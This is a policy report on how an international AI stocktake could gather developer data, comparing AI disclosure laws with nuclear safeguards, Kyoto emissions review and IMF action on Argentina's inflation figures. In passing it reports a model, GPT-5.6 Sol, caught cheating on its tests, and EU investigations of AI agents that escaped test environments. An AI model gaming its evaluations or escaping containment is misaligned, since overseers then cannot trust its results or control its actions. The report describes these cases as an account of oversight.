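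Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at a Stanford event. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In a later press release, BIS called it a pilot survey.

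BIS proposed regular reporting that September. Under the draft rule in Federal Register (2024), the process would have worked like this:

1. Each quarter, a company emails BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it.
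4. If BIS needs clarification, the company has seven days to reply.
5. A company with nothing further to report confirms this for seven more quarters.

The result would have been a regular series that included developers' plans, which outside trackers can rarely see.

BIS seems to have published none of the survey answers. The closest to an official figure is its estimate, in the draft rule, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is vague for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have known more than it could publish, because the Act forbids publishing such answers unless the President decides that keeping them secret is contrary to the national defence.

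BIS also wrote that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an article by Epoch AI. Although BIS had answers from a mandatory survey, it publicly relied on a tracker that makes its estimates from outside the companies.

### What replaced the order

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because the duty came from an executive order, he could end it without a vote in Congress. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that the revocation halted both the draft rule and companies' duty to submit safety test results.

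Quarterly reporting therefore never began. If BIS had finished the rule in time for the April 2025 deadline, it would have received seven rounds of notifications by October 2026. Outsiders had never seen any of the data, so they lost nothing they had been using. But unlike Papers with Code, the survey left nothing that a researcher could preserve or continue.

Trump signed a partial replacement, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access, though participation is voluntary. The order focuses on models' cyberattack and defence capabilities, and the government's tests for which models qualify are classified. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*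 (2026) reports that some people involved had pushed for a mandatory scheme, but that the final text rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing.

The government also had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its standards institute, NIST, access to major new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. An international reviewer learns less from a classified test than from a published score, even if the classified test is better.

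### What the EU's AI Act yields

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties that have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

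The technical documentation would be the most useful disclosure for a stocktake. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include a model's number of parameters, training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, several of which leading developers withhold from the public. Providers must hand it over only if the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, requests it. The Office may therefore have these figures for some models and not others.

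The Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a model will pass it, so the Commission can hear about a model before its release.

The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have published the list or said how many notifications it has received. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission wouldn't say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

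A list would help reviewers check trackers. For example, if Epoch AI estimated that a listed model used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the threshold, reviewers would have a reason to re-examine the estimate. The estimate could still be right, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. An unlisted model could also be above the threshold, because its provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk.

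The training summaries are public, but they arrived slowly. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including these summaries. More summaries had appeared by the time the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models lacked one. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which the lab found a summary.

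The lab gave most summaries a C for transparency and a C− or D for usefulness. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, without saying which version, so nobody can look up which pages their models were trained on. None named the websites it had crawled. The lab also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR caught cheating on its tests. OpenAI may have a lawful reason, since a model built on Luna without significant changes might not need its own summary. The grades reflect the lab's reading of the law, not a regulator's decision, but anyone can easily confirm that the facts are missing.

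Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require providers to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models on the market before August 2025 comply, so the EU will have little data on older models.

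In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice, with formal powers for when talking isn't enough. Dialogues may well improve safety faster than a legal dispute would, but they are less useful as a source of statistics, because a regulator that asks each company different questions can't compare the answers. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still partly decide for themselves what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough, and that the Act doesn't make them disclose that these were choices. Lena proposes a public classification of such decisions so that outsiders can see how companies differ.

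The Office has some help with checking. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, who could reveal that a company had submitted a false figure. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments. The investigations may show how much the Commission can learn about a model that a company uses only internally. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

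### American states and China

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every covered developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe the kind of information they removed, so readers can at least tell a redaction from a question the company never considered.

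Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is one of the few legal duties specifically aimed at systems that outsiders can't test, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

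New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditors would be the first outsiders in any of the three states with a routine legal duty to check whether a company does what it has published.

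From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. This could become the first official count of AI incidents based on mandatory reports instead of news articles. But it will omit any incident a developer hides, and if New York also publishes a total, both could include the same incident.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services open to the public. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials tested models with large sets of questions, many of them politically sensitive, and reviewed training data. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of registered services and is one of the few regulators to have released a running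 total, which had reached 346 by the end of March 2025. But the total counts approved products, and the public list gives neither their training compute nor their test results, so reviewers can't compare it with Epoch AI's count of notable Chinese models.

### Where the thresholds fall

If a reviewer used legal notifications as an indicator, the results would depend on the thresholds that trigger them. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 35% of its peak speed, training a model at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $16 million, and training one at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> costs about $160 million. The EU should therefore be notified of many more models than California is.

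DeepSeek's V3, one of the most discussed models of 2025, used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Uncertainty about a model's compute makes it hard for outsiders to spot a missing notification, but V3 would have been exempt even if its compute were known exactly. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the American draft's reliance on compute thresholds. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a Californian policy report that any such threshold will become obsolete as training methods improve or as developers use more compute to run models. It still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, and wanted lawmakers to make the compute thresholds easy to update.

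Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months, so the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising. If the Commission raised the threshold, the number of notifications would drop immediately, even if the industry had not changed. Counts from before and after the change would not be comparable in a stocktake unless the Commission also kept collecting data at the old threshold.

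### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies object most strongly to revealing trade secrets. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, replies that disclosure to a regulator differs from publication, because officials can read sensitive documents in a secure facility and are legally bound to keep them secret. Financial and competition authorities already handle company secrets this way. Gauci also cites a 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company couldn't refuse to explain its method simply by invoking trade secrets. A court or supervisory authority has to weigh the interests in each case. The judgment concerned data protection, not the AI Act, but it makes a blanket refusal harder to defend.

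Gauci also argues that Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, lets companies obstruct regulators. The wording only partly supports this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* places the duty of secrecy on the authorities and gives companies no right to withhold anything. A company could still fight a request by arguing that the data aren't "strictly necessary", the limit the article sets on what authorities may ask for.

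Confidential disclosure is good enough for a regulator, which can act on a figure without publishing it. But it doesn't help a public assessment much, because readers need to see the figure.

The security objection is stronger for some data than for others. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, stressed how sensitive the information in the American reports would be, and BIS agreed. But BIS planned to take notifications by email while it was still asking the public how to store the answers, which can't have eased concerns about security. The Congressional Research Service similarly warns that, under the 2026 order, a government store of model details and cyber-threat data could attract attackers. A stocktake, however, needs figures such as last year's total training compute, not details of a company's defences.

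Cost is the weakest objection. BIS estimated that complying with the draft rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. Split among 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each. CCIA asked BIS to let a company with nothing new to report confirm only that a model or cluster was still in operation, which seems reasonable. Even if BIS's estimate was several times too low, the cost would be trivial for a company that spends $160 million on a training run. Companies do face more work when several governments ask for similar information in different forms, but a common form would reduce it.

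### What an international body could receive

The table compares the main disclosure duties. The last column gives the most likely reading of each law, because no international body seems to have tested any of them.

| Duty | What developers report | Who receives it | Public? | Who checks it? | Could an international body receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training plans, security, test results, clusters | Commerce Department | No | The department had powers to inspect | Only if the President had allowed disclosure |
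| EU technical documentation | Parameters, training compute, energy and more | AI Office, on request | No | The AI Office can evaluate the model | No clear legal route |
| EU notification | That a model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Commission | Only the planned list | Commission | The list, once published |
| EU training summary | Sources of training data | Everyone | Yes | AI Office; outside researchers | Yes |
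| California, published documents | Risk framework, report on each new model | Everyone | Yes, with redactions | No routine check | Yes |
| California, confidential reports | Incidents, risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly incident totals from 2027 | No routine check | The totals |
| New York, from 2027 | Risk framework, incidents | Everyone for the framework, the state for incidents | Framework | No routine audit | The framework |
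| Illinois, from 2027 | Risk framework, among other duties | Everyone for the framework | Framework | Independent auditors from 2028 | The framework |
| China | Security assessment, registration details | Cyberspace Administration | List of services | Officials test services | The list |

Policies and lists are mostly public, but the quantities a stocktake would track go to regulators in confidence. Article 78 allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. It doesn't mention international organisations, and the UN panel would have difficulty qualifying because it is not a regulator. California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention any foreign or international body.

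Under the EU's rules, authorities may request only the data they need to assess risks and use their own powers, so the Commission probably couldn't demand figures just to pass them to an international review. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it. If a stocktake took place every five years, the Commission could have lawfully deleted the earlier figures needed for comparison by the time of the next one.

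Publishing totals would avoid some of these problems, but there are so few frontier developers that a total can reveal what one of them used. Suppose three developers used 1, 2 and 6 units of training compute, and a regulator publishes the sum of 9. If the smallest has already published its own figure, the developer that used 2 can subtract both numbers from the total and learn that its largest rival used 6. The Commission could publish ranges instead, or wait a year or two until the figures matter less to competitors. Until a regulator does something like this, international reviewers will still have to cite Epoch AI, even though they know the Commission has better numbers.

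## What nuclear, climate and economic bodies do when declared data fail

Like international reviewers of AI, nuclear inspectors, climate reviewers and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) depend on figures from the parties they review. All three start from what states declare about themselves, and all three have had to respond when a declaration was missing or false.

### How inspectors check a uranium declaration

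The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare all its nuclear material. Iran's agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to IAEA (2026).

Nuclear inspectors test a declaration for correctness and completeness. It is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, in the stated form and amount, and complete if the state has left nothing out. If a state accurately declares 100 kg of uranium but keeps another 20 kg in an unlisted warehouse, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

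Checking correctness is mostly bookkeeping:

unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a nuclear plant starts with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 547 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 3 kg is measurement error or theft. They weigh containers and take samples, then use seals and cameras so they don't have to remeasure everything at each visit.

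Checking that a declaration is complete is harder, because inspectors can't weigh material they haven't been shown. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary second agreement. It requires participating states to declare more, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacture, and lets inspectors visit other places at short notice. Enrichment also leaves microscopic particles behind, so inspectors can wipe a wall with a cloth and find evidence of work that ended years earlier.

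### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Iran began applying the protocol in January 2016 under a nuclear deal with six powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began abandoning its own commitments a year later. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021 and, in June 2022, removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal.

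Between those dates some cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings. In 2021 remarks quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned that the agency's confidence in its "continuity of knowledge" was declining, meaning its unbroken record of what has happened to an item since inspectors last checked it. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the agency loses track of the material after too long without oversight.

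Inspectors can't fully reconstruct a period they missed by visiting later. Suppose they last counted 1,000 centrifuge rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside the machines that enrich uranium. Three years later the state shows them 1,600 and says it made 600 in the meantime. All 1,600 may be real, but the workshop could have made 900 and sent 300 somewhere else. Purchase records and interviews might narrow the range, but the inspectors still wouldn't have witnessed how many rotors were made.

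The IAEA says it can't restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It doesn't say this about enriched uranium, probably because inspectors were still measuring that until June 2025 and could weigh it again if Iran gave them access to it. The agency gives the date it last checked each item, and the earliest and latest dates are more than four years apart.

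| Item | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Online enrichment monitor | June 2022 |
| Uranium stocks and fuels | 17 May 2025 |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA could still estimate what Iran had on the day the attacks began, using Iran's declarations, inspections up to the day before and the plants' past output. It put the total at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. By the agency's usual yardstick of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, the 60% stock would be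 enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further to weapons grade, which is about 90%.

Those precise figures describe a single day. Since then the agency has relied on commercial satellite images and open sources for the bombed sites. The images show which buildings were hit, but not how much uranium is in a tunnel. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, points out that the IAEA can no longer report the size, location or chemical form of the stock. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, adds that the IAEA couldn't draw a conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several sites.

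The IAEA knows about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan only because Iran declared its plans for the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, but the attacks began that morning. Inspectors had still not seen the plant 17 months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Diplomacy hasn't reopened the sites. On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's board demanded details of the stock, and Iran told the agency that their Cairo agreement was no longer valid (IAEA, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. Iran says that talks on monitoring can't proceed under threat of attack, but that it is committed to resuming its obligations when conditions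 allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The safety concern is real, since the IAEA itself withdrew its staff for safety reasons in 2025. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany cite Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle now prevents a return.

The treaty gives the IAEA a right to inspect and a board that can press for access, but neither can force a state to admit inspectors. No international body has even a right to inspect AI developers. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest, and its powers cover models on the EU market. Incomplete declarations would be just as serious a problem for AI, because a developer could describe every released model accurately and leave out one it uses only internally.

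AI also leaves physical traces, mainly chips, buildings and electricity use, but they reveal less than uranium does. An inspector can't swab an H100 to find out what it trained last year, and copying a model's weights takes nothing away from the original. A developer's own computing logs would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's camera recordings. If nobody outside has access to those logs, or the developer deletes them, a later count of the chips won't show how they were used in the meantime.

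Cost is a weaker obstacle. In 2025 the IAEA put the annual cost of monitoring Iran under the Additional Protocol and the nuclear deal at €10.4 million, with €4.6 million coming from voluntary contributions. An AI training run at California's reporting threshold costs roughly fifteen times as much.

### The Kyoto adjustment

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries had binding emission limits for 2008–2012 and submitted a yearly inventory of their greenhouse gases, which expert teams reviewed. If part of an inventory was missing or didn't follow the agreed methods, Article 5.2 allowed the team to use its own estimate for that part, called an adjustment.

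The UNFCCC's decision 20/CMP.1 sets out the procedure. Reviewers could calculate an adjustment only after the country had had a chance to fix the problem:

1. Within 25 weeks of the submission deadline, the reviewers send the country a list of problems.
2. The country has six weeks to comment or revise its figures.
3. If a problem remains, the reviewers have eight weeks to calculate an adjustment and draft their report.
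4. The country has four weeks to accept or reject it. If it disagrees, the dispute goes to the Protocol's Compliance Committee.

The whole process could therefore take 43 weeks. Reviewers normally started with a simple default method from the IPCC. If no more than two years were missing from a sound series, they were supposed to extend the series instead. Their lower-priority options were to estimate emissions from a variable that correlates with them, such as GDP, or to use averages from similar countries.

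They then multiplied the result by a conservativeness factor:

adjusted estimate = basic estimate × conservativeness factor

This made the adjustment a conservative default, a deliberately unfavourable value that a reviewer assigns when a party doesn't supply its own. The factor depended on how uncertain that kind of estimate usually is.

| Usual uncertainty | Factor for emissions, 2008–2012 | Factor for emissions in the base year |
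|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10–30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 30–50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50–100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The factors run in opposite directions because a country's allowance was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. A high estimate for 2008–2012 used up more of the allowance and a low estimate for the base year made it smaller, so both errors hurt the country that had failed to report.

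If a hypothetical country reports no methane from its 10 million cattle, a default of 50 kg per animal gives a basic estimate of 500,000 tonnes. Reviewers multiply this by 1.12, the factor for methane from livestock digestion, and enter 560,000 tonnes. If the figure were missing for the base year, they would multiply by 0.89 and enter 445,000 tonnes. If the country had a sound figure for methane per animal and lacked only the size of its herd, they would adjust only the herd count, by a factor of 1.02.

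The penalty is mild. The UNFCCC set the factors at the 75th percentile of the likely range for emissions in 2008–2012, so the adjusted figure should be too high about three times in four. A country with unusually high emissions could still gain by not reporting them. If the invented country's cattle really emitted 700,000 tonnes, it would do better to report nothing and accept 560,000. Reviewers could use a different factor if they judged the result not conservative enough, but they first had to suspect that the country was unusual. An adjustment could never reduce a country's emissions for 2008–2012 below its own estimate, so a country couldn't gain by submitting an inflated figure and waiting for a correction.

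Reviewers' substitute data weren't always independent. Under the decision, reviewers were to prefer international databases whose figures had come from the countries themselves. A reviewer who filled a gap with numbers from the International Energy Agency might be using figures that the government under review had sent to the agency.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries needed acceptable reporting to trade emission allowances. In April 2008 the Compliance Committee suspended Greece from trading because of problems with its system for compiling inventories. Greece fixed the problems and could trade again by November. The Protocol worked much less well on countries that didn't want to be in it. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

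Kyoto's reviewers could fill gaps in countries' data because countries had agreed in advance to the method and the consequences. The reviewers could also work from physical quantities, such as cattle and tonnes of fuel, and published estimates of how much gas each produces. AI offers some comparable quantities, since outsiders can estimate training compute from chips or parameters, but no developer has agreed to let a reviewer's estimate replace its own. No AI limit or trading scheme depends on these estimates either, so the only effect of an unfavourable one would be some damage to the developer's reputation.

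### When the United States stopped reporting

The Paris Agreement kept expert review but not the adjustment, which its parent treaty, the UNFCCC, also lacks. Each industrialised party to the UNFCCC must submit a national inventory by 15 April every year. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed the deadline and, for the first time since 1997, didn't publish its inventory. E&E News reported that the agency never explained why. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave the treaty. The exit takes effect in February 2027, according to *The University of Maryland steps up* (Lyon, 2026). The obligation applies until then, but the row for the United States in the UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) is blank.

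The first gap was easy to fill because the EPA had already finished the 2025 inventory. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it online. EDF says the records included the full text and extensive underlying information. A records request can only obtain documents that already exist, so the same method couldn't produce the 2026 edition, which the EPA doesn't seem to have started.

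The University of Maryland then compiled an inventory itself. *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026) used the EPA's methods to estimate emissions from 1990 to 2024. It put gross emissions for 2024 at 6,205 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, down 5.1% since 1990 and almost unchanged from 2023. After subtracting what forests and other land absorbed, the net figure was 5,299 million tonnes.

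Lyon labels the net figure "total GHG emissions", so comparing it with an older gross total would wrongly suggest that emissions had fallen by about 15%.

The Maryland team could do this largely because other federal agencies were still publishing data. Its sources include the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Forest Service. Burning a tonne of a given fuel releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide, so good fuel statistics can be used to estimate emissions from burning fuel, the largest source. If the government had stopped publishing those statistics too, knowing the EPA's methods would have helped much less.

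They could not apply the full EPA method to every 2024 value, so they extrapolated some, and they did not run a new uncertainty analysis. Future editions may also lose data from individual plants. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending reporting for 46 categories of facilities and suppliers after the 2024 data (EPA, 2026). EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) then moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to 30 October 2026 while the agency considered the rest of the proposal. If those reports end, a university could still estimate an industry's total emissions but could not reliably say how much each plant emitted.

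Gaps in the federal data also affected others who relied on it. Maine had to delay its emissions report until the Maryland researchers and a group of states had filled in the missing dataset, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). The researchers were also updating a tool for state estimates that the EPA had failed to renew.

International assessments continued. In January 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated from preliminary economic and energy data that American emissions had risen by 2.4% in 2025 (Gaffney and King, 2026, *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*). In October 2026, NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) reported that the UN had singled out the United States as the only major economy with a dramatic rise in 2025. Both found an increase, though they may rely on some of the same energy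 statistics.

Epoch AI, which also publishes its methods, is the equivalent of the Maryland team for AI assessments, but no official source like the Energy Information Administration would keep counting chips or computing if developers stopped disclosing figures. Freedom of information laws are of limited use because they cover only records that governments hold, and companies hold most of the missing AI figures. Governments often exempt the confidential reports they do receive from companies.

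### Argentina's inflation

Argentina's government kept publishing inflation figures, but they were wrong. In January 2007 it replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. Official inflation then fell well below private economists' estimates. The government had a financial reason to prefer low figures because it owed payments on bonds linked to the index.

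In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo compared official inflation figures with prices from the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. Software collected the prices every day from October 2007 to March 2011. In Argentina they rose by about 20% a year, compared with 8% in the official index. Over three and a half years, those rates amount to increases of around 90% and around 30%.

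Cavallo's result is convincing because the same method came close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. One supermarket's website is a narrow sample that leaves out rents, school fees and most other services, and this could have explained the gap. But if online prices always ran too high, they should have done so in those four countries too.

In 2011 Argentina's commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, used a fair-trading law to fine several local consultancies 500,000 pesos each, more than $100,000 at the time, for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress got around the fines by publishing the average of the private estimates under their own names, without identifying the firms. Courts later annulled some of the fines.

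| Period | Official inflation | Outside estimate | Source of the outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 to March 2011, yearly average | 8% | 20% | Online supermarket prices |
| 2012 | 10.8% | 25.6% | Average of private estimates, published by legislators |
| 2014 | 23.9% | 38.5% | Average of private estimates, published by legislators |

The congressional average was more exposed to error than Cavallo's index because readers couldn't see which firms it included or how each collected its prices. But in both 2012 and 2014 it was about 15 percentage points above the official rate, a gap too large for a few differences in method to explain.

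The IMF had a legal basis for acting on Argentina's data, because Article VIII, section 5 of its Articles of Agreement obliges members to supply economic data, including price indices, as accurately as they practicably can. For some time the IMF printed Argentina's figures with a warning, and its staff also looked at private and provincial estimates. In September 2012 its board gave the country three months to improve. On 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure over the inflation and GDP data, its first against any member, and set a new deadline of 29 September.

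The threat behind the censure was weak. A member that keeps breaching its obligations can lose access to IMF loans, then its voting rights and finally its membership, but Argentina had repaid its IMF debt in 2006 and wasn't seeking new loans. Argentina did introduce a new national price index in early 2014, which showed prices rising by 3.7% in January alone, but the gap soon opened again, as the table shows.

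The real repair began after an election, when a new government took office in December 2015, declared a statistical emergency and suspended the index. Until INDEC had a new index ready in June 2016, it referred users to those of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis, whose statistics offices had kept working. The IMF lifted the censure on 9 November 2016, nearly ten years after the trouble began. The censure made the old numbers harder to defend, but it probably mattered less than the change of government.

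Outsiders can collect prices because shops have to show them to customers. They can similarly test released AI models repeatedly without a developer's permission. Cavallo's use of four countries for comparison also applies to AI. An outsider can test the accuracy of an estimation method on developers who publish their figures before applying it to those who don't. But outsiders have no comparable way to see training compute, usage or the results of internal safety tests.

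The IMF's legal power to require data would work less well for AI. The rule binds states, and the same section exempts them from supplying data detailed enough to reveal the affairs of individual companies. That exemption hardly matters for a price index built from thousands of shops. But an AI assessor mostly needs to know about the affairs of a few companies, so a copy of the IMF's rule would exempt the most important figures.

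Argentina's own record remained damaged after the censure ended. INDEC now tells users to treat its series from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations. Evidence of how prices changed in those years comes largely from the provinces, the private forecasters and the prices that Cavallo's software saved.

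## How a stocktake could check sources, fill gaps and handle withdrawals

Without an agreement like Kyoto's, an AI stocktake would need better access to developers' data and rules for what to do when it doesn't get that data.

### Proposals for getting the data

The least demanding proposal is a scientific panel with a regular channel to companies. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a panel partly to narrow the information gap between companies with expensive AI labs and everyone else. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Morse, Trager and Lall suggested adding an industry advisory council that would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. They expected companies to share more if the exchange were regular. They may be right, but a company could attend every meeting without disclosing any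 figures. The General Assembly ultimately allowed the panel to consult outside experts only informally.

Pouget and colleagues propose that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise it before publication. They think national AI safety institutes could do this. Before sharing data, companies would need to know how the intermediary planned to use it. There are also so few frontier developers that readers could still identify one from anonymous totals.

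Another option is to let vetted reviewers see the confidential data directly. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort access into six types, from sending queries to inspecting a model's internals or the machines it runs on, and rate each type against security risks such as model theft and stolen passwords. A developer could then grant the least access that a question requires, for a limited time. For example, a reviewer checking last year's training compute needs the company's computing records, not its model weights. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier labs took part in its workshops. Their involvement may make companies more willing to accept the framework, but it also gave companies a chance to shape it.

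Independent audits would go further. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | Duration | What auditors would see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Yes, with early pilots done |
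| 2 | Months at least | Some model internals, computing records, past incidents, staff from several teams | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Several years | All models' internals, detailed logs and computing accounts | Not yet |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception | Not yet |

Level 2 is the first level that would help much with a stocktake's figures, because it includes records of how a company divides its computing power. But Brundage and colleagues say that audits at the two lower levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. They also warn that an auditor could correctly approve a company's public model and miss a riskier internal one.

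The auditors would need a source of income that doesn't compromise them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could face the same problem, since there are only a few frontier developers. The group recommends looking urgently for other ways to pay auditors and creating a body that can revoke their accreditation. Some of Brundage's colleagues on the paper work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if audits became common. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes a new nonprofit that aims to make such audits universal. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some people read the EU's AI Act and its code of practice as already implying a need for independent auditors.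 A clear legal duty would be better, since a company can decline a voluntary audit.

A registry would require new laws. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made an early case for one. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, propose that governments make developers report qualifying models before releasing them to the public. If every model had one official entry, a tracker, an auditor and a regulator could at least be sure they meant the same model. However, a reporting duty triggered by public release could miss models that a company uses only internally.

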